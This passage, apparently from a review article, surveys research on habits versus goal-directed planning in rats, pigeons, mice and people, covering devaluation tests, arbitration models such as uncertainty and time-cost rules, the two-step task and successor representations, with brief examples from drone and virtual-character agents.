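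Heyes and Dickinson's *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995) presents a more striking case, a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signaled food and pecked at the stimulus whenever it appeared. The experimenter then introduced an omission schedule, in which any peck canceled the food. The pigeon kept pecking at first, but because the stimulus no longer came before food, the pecking gradually died out. The food then returned, and the bird started to peck again. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson report that it often continues indefinitely.

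A bird that wanted the food and understood that pecking prevented it would have stopped for good. A Q-learner would also have stopped, because its cached value for pecking would have fallen toward 0 while the value of holding back rose. The pigeon seems to peck because the stimulus is paired with food, regardless of what the pecking brings about.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to this whole approach. They pointed out that testing any hypothesis requires other assumptions, so a researcher can always blame a failed prediction on one of those. They also thought that the criteria neglected animals' evolutionary history and natural surroundings. They suggested that occasional success might sustain a mistaken belief on omission schedules. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks kept approaching a food bowl that they could reach only by moving away from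 it, but they still got food about 30% of the time. Allen and Bekoff added that mental states, perhaps including a bee's cognitive map, might affect behavior without this kind of practical reasoning, so an action could fail the test and still be a sign of them.

Heyes and Dickinson replied that they had never regarded any single experiment as decisive. They worried more about seeing purpose where there is none. People see purpose so readily, even in a sunflower turning toward the light, that researchers need to specify what would count as evidence against it. Their answer about omission schedules is convincing. Occasional food after a peck could sustain a pigeon's belief that pecking works, but the pigeon started pecking again after trials in which it had received food without pecking.

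Their answer about maps is weaker. They asked how anyone could know that a map means something to the bee, and not just to the human observer, unless the bee acts rationally in light of it. Evolution can make unreasoned behavior look sensible in an animal's normal surroundings, so they recommended studying animals in unusual situations, where such behavior is less likely to look sensible. This is good advice about where to find evidence, but a lack of evidence does not show that the animal has no such mental state. Tolman's late-rewarded rats, for instance, showed little of what they knew about their maze until they had found food there.

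### Learning what an outcome is worth

Heyes and Dickinson themselves gave an example of how the test can mislead. The planner in the maze started with a value for water when a rat is thirsty, but real rats may have to learn this value first.

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, describe experiments in which Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever for either sugar water or dry pellets, and to pull a chain for the other. They then made the rats thirsty and tested them without reward. The rats pressed more when the lever had earned sugar water rather than pellets, but only if they had previously consumed both while thirsty. Without that experience, they pressed equally in either case. Psychologists call learning a reward's value in this way incentive learning.

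Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern when a need became weaker. They first let some rats drink a flavored solution while thirsty and others drink it while not thirsty. All the rats then learned to press for the solution while thirsty. Before the unrewarded test, half of them could drink as much water as they liked. Each group had eight rats, and by the last training session the rats were making about 300 presses in half an hour.

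| State when first given the solution | State at the test | Presses at the test, compared with the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Only the first group differed reliably from the rest. The rats in the second row were no longer thirsty, but they had never tried the solution in that state, so they kept pressing as if it were worth as much as before. When the solution became available again, both groups that were not thirsty pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty ones did, so it was worth less to them. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues report a similar result with hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*.

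Another experiment by Lopez and colleagues suggests that rats trained like those in the second row do connect the action with its outcome, although an experimenter who tested only the rats in that row would have concluded that they were pressing out of habit. 36 rats learned to work for two drinks, each produced by a different action, after trying one drink when thirsty and the other when not. Once they were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action that produced the drink they had tried when not thirsty. In the maze example, this means that a rat can have an accurate record of where its actions lead but an outdated entry for what it will find there.

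Illness may work the same way. Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once after the rats drank sugar water. The rats later pressed less for it only if they had tasted it again before the test. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that a rat has to taste the drink again to learn that it now dislikes it. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats pressed less even without a second taste.

Balleine and colleagues traced the conflict to how close the action is to the reward. Pressing was closer to the reward in Rescorla's boxes, where rats could reach the food without pushing open a panel, than in Balleine and Dickinson's, where they had to push one open. In Balleine and colleagues' chain experiment, the two groups had performed at nearly the same rates during training, about six earlier actions and seven later ones a minute. In the unrewarded test, the rats that had been ill right after the session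 cut back on the later action immediately, without having to taste the drink again. In a second experiment, the earlier action declined only in rats that had tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues attribute the immediate drop to classical conditioning. If they are right, the same rat can pass the test on one action without considering its outcome and fail on another because it has not yet tasted the drink again.

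### The trouble with people

If practice turns actions into habits in rats, it should do so in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show this. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one until they were full. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but people trained for three days kept pressing for it.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to produce habits through extra training. In one experiment, 74 students learned to avoid mild shocks to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist was safe. A student acting out of habit would still press the pedal for that wrist. A second experiment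 used loud noise in place of shocks, a third used a different task with rewards, and the last two repeated Tricomi's. In none of them did longer training make people less sensitive to devaluation.

People may form habits but override them. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) discusses this possibility and cites experiments in which people acted out of habit when they had to respond very quickly, but acted for the sake of the outcome when they had more time.

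Two other groups repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found no effect of extra training. But most of their participants kept pressing for the snack they had just filled up on, even after a single day of training. Both groups concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further training adds little. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that the snack had never become worthless. The participants knew they would not have to eat their winnings right away, so they might have wanted the snack for later. They might also have pressed because they were bored.

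To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. After training, one of the two outcomes began to signal a loss of money. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. The amount of training again made no difference, but this time most participants cut back on the response that now cost them money. The devaluation had tended to work less well for those who did not, and some of them had misunderstood the instructions. The two earlier replications showed the same relation between weak devaluation and apparent habit.

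Together, the switch to money and the reanalysis of the snack experiments make it likely that many of the people who looked habitual were still pressing for something they wanted. The switch to money is not enough on its own, because a financial loss also gives people a stronger reason to override a habit. The reanalysis avoids that problem, but the researchers had not planned it in advance.

Even a valid devaluation may affect only some of a person's responses. In *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, Reed had people invest in two fictional countries by pressing a key, then told them that one country's currency had collapsed to a thousandth of its value. People whose investments paid off on a ratio schedule then made fewer presses within rapid bursts in that country, but the presses that began a burst, after a pause of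 more than a second, were largely unaffected. Reed thinks that people start a burst out of habit and continue it for the sake of the outcome. If so, the activity as a whole can't be classed as either a habit or a goal-directed action.

### Mice that keep pressing

Mice fit the classic pattern better. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. The mice's heads were held still, which lets researchers follow individual brain cells over many days. Once the mice had learned to press, they all moved to interval schedules and spent either two or seven days on the final one. They then had two unrewarded ten-minute tests, one after 45 minutes of free access to the flavor they had worked for and one after the same access to the other flavor.

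The mice with less training pressed less after filling up on their own flavor, while the overtrained mice pressed about equally in both tests. Weak devaluation is a less likely explanation here than in people, because both groups had the same opportunity to fill up, and it was enough to make the mice with less training press less. Their response also shows that an interval schedule does not always produce habits quickly.

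The mice then took an omission test, in which a drink arrived every 20 seconds but any press restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more and so received fewer drinks, and they also pressed more in an unrewarded test the next day. This agrees with the devaluation result but is not independent evidence that they lacked a world model, because a Q-learner with a strongly established value for pressing would also have taken longer to stop.

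### What a failed test shows

An animal fails the devaluation test when its rate of responding in that situation does not measurably change after a treatment meant to make an outcome, such as food, less valuable. The animal may be acting out of habit, but it is also possible that the outcome kept its value or that the animal did not learn of the change. A small experiment can also miss a real drop in responding. Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives by checking that each animal refuses the food, letting it taste the food after the treatment, and showing that animals with less training respond less after the same treatment.

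An animal acting from genuine habit may still have a world model. It may know what the lever produces but not use that knowledge when it presses. Manusky and colleagues found that inhibiting the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region previously linked to habits, made overtrained mice sensitive to devaluation again. According to Bouton, moving an animal to a different setting or giving it unexpected rewards can also restore goal-directed control, which suggests that habits suppress this control without erasing it.

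The failure also does not show that the animal is indifferent to outcomes in general. As Bouton points out, the rat that keeps pressing for sickening pellets would reject one if offered it. Whether the habit itself could still express a desire depends on what a desire is.

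## What decides whether habit or planning takes control?

Manusky and colleagues' results in mice suggest that a habit can override goal-directed control without destroying it. When an animal has both, they can lead to different actions, and researchers call the process that determines which one it takes arbitration. The main theories describe arbitration as an algorithm but differ on what it compares.

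### Trusting the more certain system

In the theory that Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005, a cached learner and a planner run side by side. Each estimates the value of every available action and how uncertain that estimate is. For each action, the animal uses the less uncertain of the two estimates. It then picks an action partly at random, with higher-valued actions more likely.

Each system keeps a probability distribution over what the true value might be, and the variance of that distribution measures its uncertainty. Suppose the planner estimates the chance that pressing a lever will lead to food at 0.8, with a variance of 0.02, and the cache estimates it at 0.6, with a variance of 0.03. The animal uses the planner's estimate because its variance is lower. The variance reflects only what the system doesn't know about the true value. If a lever delivers food half the time and the animal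 knows this exactly, the variance is zero, even though the outcome of each press is unpredictable.

Early in training the planner's estimates are more certain, because information about reward spreads back through the cache only one step at a time. With practice the cache's estimates become more certain, while the planner's uncertainty levels off because each step of its search adds noise. Once the cache has the lower variance, it takes control, and the action stops responding to devaluation. This would explain why Adams's rats pressed out of habit after 500 pellets but not after 100.

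The theory also explains some exceptions. After pressing the lever, a rat must still push into a food tray. This last action is only one search step from the food, so the planner's estimate of its value contains less noise. In one experiment, overtrained rats kept pressing for devalued food but visited the tray less. The evidence is thin, since the difference in tray visits was significant only when data from several groups were pooled.

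Rats that press two levers for two foods also stay sensitive to devaluation after long training. Both simulated systems gradually discard old observations. If only the last 40 trials count, a rat that divides its time between two levers has about 20 for each. This shortage lowers the cache's accuracy more, because the cache needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

Balleine and Dickinson thought that their rats had to re-taste the drink that had made them ill to learn that they now disliked it. On the uncertainty theory, the extra taste reduces the uncertainty in the planner's estimate of the drink's value, which returns control from the cache to the planner. Daw and colleagues therefore made a new prediction, that rats whose caching system has been disabled should not need the extra taste.

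### What planning costs in time

In this theory the planner works on every choice, even when the cache wins, so forming a habit saves no time. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed a rule under which it does. The animal plans only if the information is worth more than the reward it would lose while thinking:

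VPI(a) > R × τ

R is the average reward per second the animal has been getting, and τ is the number of seconds it takes to work out the value of action a. VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much the animal can expect to gain by learning the true value of a. The gain is zero unless the knowledge would change the animal's choice, either because action a looked best but is worse than the runner-up, or because another action looked best but action a is better.

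Suppose the rat at the start of the maze has cached values of 4 for left and 3 for right. It is sure about right, but its experience so far leaves the true value of left equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6. If the value is 2, planning would lead the rat to go right instead and gain 1. Otherwise it would go left anyway, so the VPI is 1/3. If planning takes two seconds and the rat has been getting 0.1 units of reward a second, it forgoes 0.2 by planning. That is less than the VPI, so planning is worthwhile. After more training, the possible values of left might be 3.5, 4 and 4.5. All of these are above 3, so the VPI is 0 and the rat acts from habit. A rat getting 0.3 a second would act from habit even before the extra training, because it would forgo 0.6 by planning.

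Keramati and colleagues simulated animals that trained for either 40 or 240 trials before the food was devalued. The animals trained for 40 trials were still planning, and they changed their behavior at once. Those trained for 240 had stopped planning after about 100 trials, so they kept pressing the lever. But as they went on earning nothing, their average reward fell. They then had less reward to lose by taking time to plan, and eventually they started planning again.

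The rule fits some findings about how long choices take. Rats at a fork in a maze often pause and look back and forth before choosing, but they do this less with practice. People take longer to respond when they have more options, until practice removes the difference. The simulations reproduce this pattern, although simulated response times rise in proportion to the number of options, while people's rise with its logarithm.

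Keramati and colleagues also compared their rule's predictions for long training with those of the uncertainty theory and Dickinson's theory. In Dickinson's theory, control depends on whether the animal experiences getting more reward when it does more.

| Actions available | Dickinson's theory | Uncertainty theory | Time-cost theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two, for the same food | Habit | Either | Planning |
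| Two, for different foods of equal value | Planning | Planning | Planning |
| Two, for foods of clearly different value | Habit | Planning | Habit |

The cases on which all three theories agree match the experiments. Keramati and colleagues knew of no tests of the other two.

They acknowledge a weakness in their rule. It assumes that the planner is always right, and it uses only the contents of the cache to determine whether to plan. When a commuter with a firmly established route hears that the road is blocked, the VPI therefore stays low and the rule gives no reason to plan, even though planning would be most helpful then.

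### The two-step task

To test such theories, researchers need to measure how much a person is planning from one choice to the next. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, a game for measuring this. In a later version with a space theme, the player picks one of two spaceships and then one of two aliens on the planet where it lands. Ship A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the blue planet 30% of the time. For ship B, the odds are reversed. Each alien gives a reward with a probability that drifts between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

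Only trials with a rare transition distinguish the two learners, because both respond the same way after a common one. Suppose the player takes ship A, lands on the blue planet, where A rarely goes, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to take ship A again, because taking it led to a reward. A planner becomes more likely to take ship B, because the alien that gave the reward is on the blue planet and B usually goes there. If the player had lost instead, the model-free learner would become less likely to take A, and the planner more likely.

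Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, give the usual formula for combining the two:

Q(a) = w × Q_planned(a) + (1 − w) × Q_cached(a)

The weight w runs from 0, for a purely model-free player, to 1, for a pure planner. It applies only to the choice of ship, because both systems use the same cached values for the aliens.

In the trial above, suppose every value starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. Landing on the blue planet produces no prediction error, because its aliens have the same value as the ship. The win then produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the value of the chosen alien to 0.75. The model-free learner also passes a fraction of this error back to the ship. With a fraction of 0.6, close to the typical estimate for the participants, the cached value of A becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.65, and B stays at 0.5.

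The planner works out each ship's value from the best alien on each planet:

- Ship A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- Ship B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

A standard rule turns the difference between the ships' values into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[Q(A) − Q(B)]))

A higher β makes choices less random. The table uses a β of 5, also close to the typical estimate.

| | Ship A | Ship B | Chance of taking A again |
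|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values only | 0.65 | 0.50 | 68% |
| Planned values only | 0.575 | 0.675 | 38% |
| Mixture with w = 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 57% |

This player would lean toward switching ships only if w were above 0.6.

The 17 adults who played the original game, for 201 trials each, had a median w of 0.39. As a group, they tended to repeat rewarded choices, but the tendency depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, so neither system alone could account for their behavior. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, an area that researchers had linked to model-free prediction errors. The signal there reflected planned values more strongly in people whose choices also reflected them more strongly. How well the formula describes people is disputed. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon,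 Seo and Lee, 2026) found that it fit new participants only slightly better than a purely model-free algorithm did.

The weight in this experiment was a constant fitted to each person's choices afterward, so it measures the balance between habit and planning but does not explain what sets that balance.

### Tracking each system's reliability

In *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) let the weight given to each system change during the task, according to how reliable its recent predictions had been. The model-free system's reliability depends on the size of its reward prediction errors. The planner's depends on state prediction errors, which measure how surprising the resulting state was. If the planner gave that state a probability of 0.7, the error is 0.3. In *States versus Rewards*, Gläscher, Daw and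 colleagues (2010) had already found separate brain signals for the two kinds of error.

This model is close to the uncertainty theory, but in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman point out two differences. The model uses a single weight for all actions, whereas in the 2005 theory control is settled separately for each action. It also includes a fixed bias toward the model-free system to represent the effort of planning.

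Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, toward the front and side of the brain, correlated with the reliability signals in Lee and colleagues' model. This makes the region a good candidate for the arbitrator, but a correlation can't show that it does the arbitrating. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) reported in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* that arbitration also depends on the complexity of the task, in combination with uncertainty about which states will follow.

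### Weighing reward against effort

Planning uses mental resources that people may need for something else. In an experiment that Kool and colleagues review, people's choices in the two-step task showed almost no planning on trials when they also had to remember two numbers. Disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses also shifted people toward model-free choices.

Kool and colleagues propose that the brain tracks how much reward each system earns in a task and subtracts a penalty for the effort of planning. Suppose planning earns an average of 5 points per trial, habit earns 4, and the effort penalty is 1.5 points. Habit then comes out ahead, 4 to 3.5. If every reward is multiplied by five, planning comes out ahead, 23.5 to 20. But if both systems earn 4 points, habit stays ahead even at higher stakes, because planning earns no extra reward to offset the effort.

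The original two-step task is a case of this last kind. Kool and colleagues simulated players with values of w from 0 to 1 and found that planners earned no more than model-free players. Among 197 real players, too, w was not reliably related to earnings (r = 0.10). One reason is that the payoffs are noisy. Each alien's chance of paying stays between 25% and 75%, so a single win or loss is weak evidence of which alien is best. A planner with poor estimates of those chances gains little from knowing how to reach each alien.

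They therefore designed a new version in which planning does increase rewards. Each trial begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second. Each planet gives a number of points, which is more informative than a win or a loss. A model-free learner must learn about each pair separately, while a planner that finds a good planet with one pair can immediately choose the ship that flies there from the other. People with a higher w did earn more points in this version (r = 0.55, among 184 players).

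Kool, Gershman and Cushman then varied the stakes in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017). A cue at the start of each trial showed players whether the rewards would be multiplied by five. Among the 98 people who played the new version, the median w rose from 0.65 at low stakes to 0.87 at high stakes. The 100 people who played the original version showed no reliable change in w, but their choices became less random at high stakes, so they had noticed the cue. People therefore seem to plan more at high stakes only when planning is likely to earn them more. The two versions also differ in other ways, such as how predictable the flights are, and one of those differences could partly explain the result.

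Theories based only on uncertainty or reliability do not predict this result, because multiplying a reward by five makes neither system more accurate. Kool and colleagues think that Keramati's rule does not easily explain it either. The rule could explain the result in the new version of the task if players multiplied their cached values by five on high-stakes trials. The VPI would then be five times as large, while the cost of time, which depends on average past reward, would stay the same. But the same reasoning predicts more planning on high-stakes trials in the original version too, because the rule assumes that planning gives the right answer.

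Any theory in which the brain weighs up whether to plan also risks an infinite regress. If it takes hard thinking to work out how much planning would help, the brain has already used the effort it was trying to save. Keramati and colleagues avoid this by calculating the VPI with a quick formula from what the cache already holds. Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain uses model-free learning to give each system a value, based on the rewards and effort that system has led to in the past, so the decision to plan would itself be something like a habit.

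### Artificial agents that arbitrate

Artificial agents face the same choice between quick stored answers and slow search. Daw and colleagues noted in 2005 that a program could make this choice repeatedly within a single decision. At each branch of the search, it would compare uncertainties to decide whether to search further or use a cached value.

In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) designed an agent for drones that closely resembles the brain theories. Like Lee and colleagues' model, it combines cached and planned values according to how reliable each system is, judged by reward and state prediction errors. It uses Q-learning for the cached values and a version of Dyna for planning, with four simulated experiences for every real one. It also learns, through a form of classical conditioning, to approach or avoid places that give off certain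 radio cues.

Guidi and colleagues tested the design in simulation, with four agents searching a grid of 24 by 36 cells for a radio transmitter. Over 60 runs, adding planning to Q-learning made the agents more efficient in the long term, though they started slowly while they built up their model. Agents with planning and conditioned cues learned fastest. The paper shows the gain in learning curves but doesn't give a figure for its size. Planning requires four extra updates for each real step. It is unclear how much the arbitration contributed, because no group of agents had both cached and planned values without it. Because Dyna plans in the background and stores the results, the arbitrator weighs two sets of stored values and does not decide when the agent should stop and think.

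Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, use arbitration for a different purpose, to make virtual characters behave more like people. Their system, GEMS, draws on a collection of 571 everyday habits, each linked to a cue. A language model selects habits that suit the character and gives each one a strength between 0 and 1. For planning, the language model suggests actions, predicts their results and scores how well each result would serve the character's goal. The character then takes the action with the highest total:

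U(a) = w × (planning score) + (1 − w) × (habit strength)

The planning score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight w starts from the character's general preference for planning and falls when the character is stressed, tired or mentally overloaded. Suppose a character who should be cooking dinner sees a phone. Cooking has a planning score of 0.9 and no habit strength, while checking the phone has a planning score of 0.3 and a habit strength of 0.9. With w at 0.7, cooking has a combined score of 0.63 and checking the phone has 0.48, so the character cooks. If stress lowers w to 0.5, cooking drops to 0.45 and checking the phone rises to 0.60, so the character checks the phone.

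In tests that included studies with 94 human participants, Bao and colleagues found that GEMS produced more humanlike behavior than earlier systems. Its arbitrator does not use uncertainty, so a stressed character relies on habit even when its plan is certain to work. Its habits also don't reduce the computation needed to make a choice, because GEMS runs its world model on the habitual action as well as the planned ones before it chooses. For example, a character that checks its phone out of habit first predicts what will happen if it does.

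## Are there only two modes of control?

Theories of arbitration start from two systems, one that looks up cached values and one that plans. Some learners fit neither description, and researchers can mistake one system for the other even with the tests they use to distinguish them.

### Storing predictions instead of values

A learner can store predictions about the future separately from what that future is worth. Peter Dayan showed in 1993 how to do this with a successor representation, a stored prediction of which states will follow, kept apart from how rewarding those states are. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* sets out the mathematics, which in its simplest form is:

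V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

The learner computes V(s), the value of state s, by multiplying M(s, s′) by R(s′), the reward in state s′, for every s′ and adding up the results. M(s, s′) is the number of times the learner expects to visit s′ after starting from s, if it keeps to its current policy. With a discount factor below 1, later visits count for less.

In the maze, the rat could keep a list of expected visits for each turn at the start. A trained, hungry rat takes the cheese whenever it goes left and the carrots whenever it goes right. Its list for the left turn therefore has a 1 for cheese and a 0 for every other food, and its list for the right turn has a 1 for carrots. Without discounting, left is worth 1 × 4 = 4 and right is worth 1 × 3 = 3. How well the rat adapts depends on what changes:

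- If the cheese becomes worthless, left is worth 1 × 0 = 0. The rat goes right immediately, as a planner would, but without searching.
- Suppose the experimenters instead swap the cheese and the carrots, then put the rat down at each junction so that it finds out. A planner combines this with what it knows about the first turn and goes right, toward the cheese. The other rat's list for the left turn still has a 1 for cheese, because only a run from the start can change it. It goes left and finds carrots.
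- If the rat becomes thirsty and only water is worth anything, a planner goes right. But the list for the right turn has a 0 for water, because the hungry rat always took the carrots. Both turns now seem worthless.

The successor representation therefore adapts at once to a new reward only on paths the learner already tends to take. After a change of route, it can adapt very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.5, one disappointing run changes the list for the left turn to half cheese and half carrots, worth 3.5. Further runs bring this value closer to 3 but never below it, so the rat switches only after it happens to try the right turn.

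A learner of this kind would pass the devaluation test without looking ahead one step at a time. Tolman's late-rewarded rats could have learned in the same way, acquiring M during their ten days without food and then needing only one meal to learn R. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* develops this kind of explanation.

An experiment has to change routes as well as rewards to separate the two kinds of learner. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes such a design. People first see two three-stimulus sequences, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped. Finally, they choose between the two starting stimuli. A cached learner would keep its old preference in both cases, an ideal planner would reverse it in both,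 and a learner with a successor representation would reverse it only when the rewards had changed.

Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, found that people adjusted to changes in both rewards and routes, but adjusted better to changes in rewards. None of the three learners alone would produce this pattern. A mixture of planning and a successor representation would, but so might a planner that found new routes harder to remember than new rewards. According to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, it is still unknown how people would acquire such a representation.

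### Habits from repetition alone

The successor representation adds something between the two modes. In *Habits without values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig challenged the idea that habits are model-free learning at all. In their theory, a habit grows stronger each time the animal repeats the action, whatever the result. The rule has this form:

H(a) ← H(a) + α [ c(a) − H(a) ]

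H(a) is the strength of the habit of taking action a in a given situation, and c(a) is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for all others. Unlike the Q-learning rule, this one doesn't include reward. With α at 0.1, repeating an action 20 times raises its habit strength from 0 to 0.88, even if the action is never rewarded.

Something else has to make the animal repeat the action at first, and in the theory this is usually goal-directed control. A rat keeps pressing a lever because it wants the food and pressing delivers it, and the repetition builds the habit. Rewarded actions therefore tend to become habits, but only because the animal repeats them. Habit formation in this theory follows Thorndike's law of exercise but not his law of effect. A chapter by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues finds similar views of habit in William James's work and in recent psychology.

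The two accounts differ on how to break a habit. If habits depend on values, learning that the outcome is now worth less should be enough. If they depend on repetition, the person has to do something else in the same situation, because only that lowers H(a). The 2019 paper's evidence comes from a computer simulation, as The Brown Daily Herald reported in *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019). It therefore shows only that repetition could produce habits like those in the experiments.

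Studies of people give the theory some support. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) reviews studies that tested the same people on both distinctions. People who were more goal-directed also made more model-based choices, but a link between habits and model-free choices has been harder to find. Habits are also difficult to produce in the laboratory, as de Wit and colleagues' five failures showed, whereas apparently model-free choices are common in the two-step task. If habits and model-free choices were the same thing, they should be about equally easy to produce.

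If Miller and colleagues are right, an animal that keeps pressing a lever for devalued food might not be using cached values, though brains may still cache them.

### Habits that look like planning

A model-free learner can look like a planner in the two-step task. In the version with spaceships, ship A usually flies to the red planet and ship B to the blue one, and switching ships after a win that followed a rare flight is taken as a sign of planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that a model-free learner can also switch this way if it treats the last result as a cue. It needs only a fixed rule: take ship A after a win on red or a loss on blue, and ship B after a win on blue or a loss on red. Q-learning can acquire this rule if the learner counts each of the four results as a separate state. A player who takes A, lands on blue and wins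 will then switch to B without predicting where B will go.

This learner is easy to detect because only the most recent trial affects its choice. A second learner estimates which planet is currently better and always chooses the same ship for a given planet. Suppose the better planet gives a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and they swap about once in 50 trials. Starting from even odds, a reward on red raises the probability that red is better to 0.80. Allowing for a possible swap lowers it to 0.79, and another reward on red raises it to 0.94. As long as red is probably better, the learner takes ship A. Its choices depend on many past trials and look very much like a planner's. Akam and colleagues consider its estimate a kind of world model, but not one that predicts what each action leads to.

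They also simplified the task to make planning more worthwhile, with one alien on each planet, clearer differences in reward and more predictable flights. A simulated planner then won on 64.9% of trials and a plain model-free learner on 59.4%, whereas both had won on about 56% in the original game. But the usual analysis, which checks whether a player repeats the last choice, now made even the model-free learner look partly model-based.

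This happened because the learner chose the better ship more often when it had a strong preference. The better ship produces more wins after common flights and more losses after rare ones. The learner therefore tended to repeat its choice after these results, as a planner would, but only because it already preferred that ship. Akam and colleagues confirmed that researchers can remove the error by accounting for whether each choice was the better one.

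Most studies of people are less prone to these problems because participants play about 200 trials, which leaves little time to discover such rules, and the experimenters explain the game beforehand. Animals need far more training, which gives them more time to discover the rules. Some people might discover them too. After extensive practice, their planning-like choices no longer suffer when they do a second task at the same time, as we would expect if those choices had become a sophisticated habit.

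One solution is to reverse the routes occasionally, so that ship A starts going mostly to blue. The rule "after a win on red, take A" then fails, but a planner can learn the new routes. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes such a task.

### Planning that looks like habit

The opposite error may be more common in people. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare were using a two-stage task to study habits when they found that rewards affected participants' choices in ways neither system could explain. They concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task, as they recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, and replaced the abstract instructions with a story. Their 2018 poster describes two versions, one about magic carpets (21 participants) and one about spaceships (24 participants). In both, the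 story gave a reason for the rare transitions.

The full study, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), found little, if any, simple model-free influence on people's choices when they received the new instructions. Simulations showed that a player who plans with a wrong idea of the task can look like a mixture of planner and model-free learner, which could have misled researchers in earlier experiments.

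For example, suppose a player plans correctly but learns only half as much from an alien after a rare flight, perhaps because the flight seemed like a mistake. All values start at 0.5. A win after a common flight with ship A puts the planned value of A ahead of B by 0.10, but a win after a rare flight puts A behind by only 0.05. For an ordinary planner, the two effects would be equal and opposite. On average, a win makes this player favor the same ship again, which researchers take as a sign of cached values, even though the player has no cached values for the ships.

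The new instructions might also have changed how people chose, rather than revealing how they already chose, because planning is easier for someone who understands the task. Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) found that people who received no explanation of a similar task began by repeating rewarded choices, and most planned only after the researchers explained its structure. So the original estimates probably overstate model-free control in people who understand the task, but people who don't may still rely on it.

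### Rats that suddenly want salt

Classical conditioning gives an animal another way to act on what it has learned. In what psychologists call Pavlovian control, a cue makes an animal approach or retreat because of what the cue predicts, whether or not the movement achieves anything. This is probably why the pigeon kept pecking even though pecking canceled its food.

In an experiment reported in 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge squirted an intensely salty solution into rats' mouths just after a lever came out of the wall. The rats soon learned to shrink away from the lever. Robinson and Berridge then used drugs to give them a strong need for sodium. The rats had never had this need before, because laboratory food contains plenty of salt. When the lever next appeared, they ran to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted the solution since the drugs took effect.

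Cached values cannot explain this. All the rats' experience with the lever had been bad, so its cached value would have been negative. Multiplying a negative value to reflect a stronger need only makes it more negative. The rats must have associated the lever with salt specifically, and the value of salt must have changed with their bodily state. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes a similar proposal from the 1980s by the psychologist Frederick Toates, that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the animal's current bodily state.

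The rats used a prediction, but approaching the lever did not get them any salt, so they were not choosing an action for its result. They also did not need the incentive learning that Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats needed before they pressed more for sugar water. They resemble Godfrey-Smith's Humean creatures, which learn which events follow which but not what their own actions bring about. Their approach to the lever therefore relied on a model-based prediction without being goal-directed.

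### Whether to drop the dichotomy

Collins and Cockburn conclude that two modes are too few to explain how brains learn. They point out that to plan, an animal has to identify its goal, know the routes, search them and act on the answer. If any of these steps fails, the animal may seem to be acting on cached values. So when researchers report that stress or a drug makes people "less model-based", we learn little about what the stress or drug has changed.

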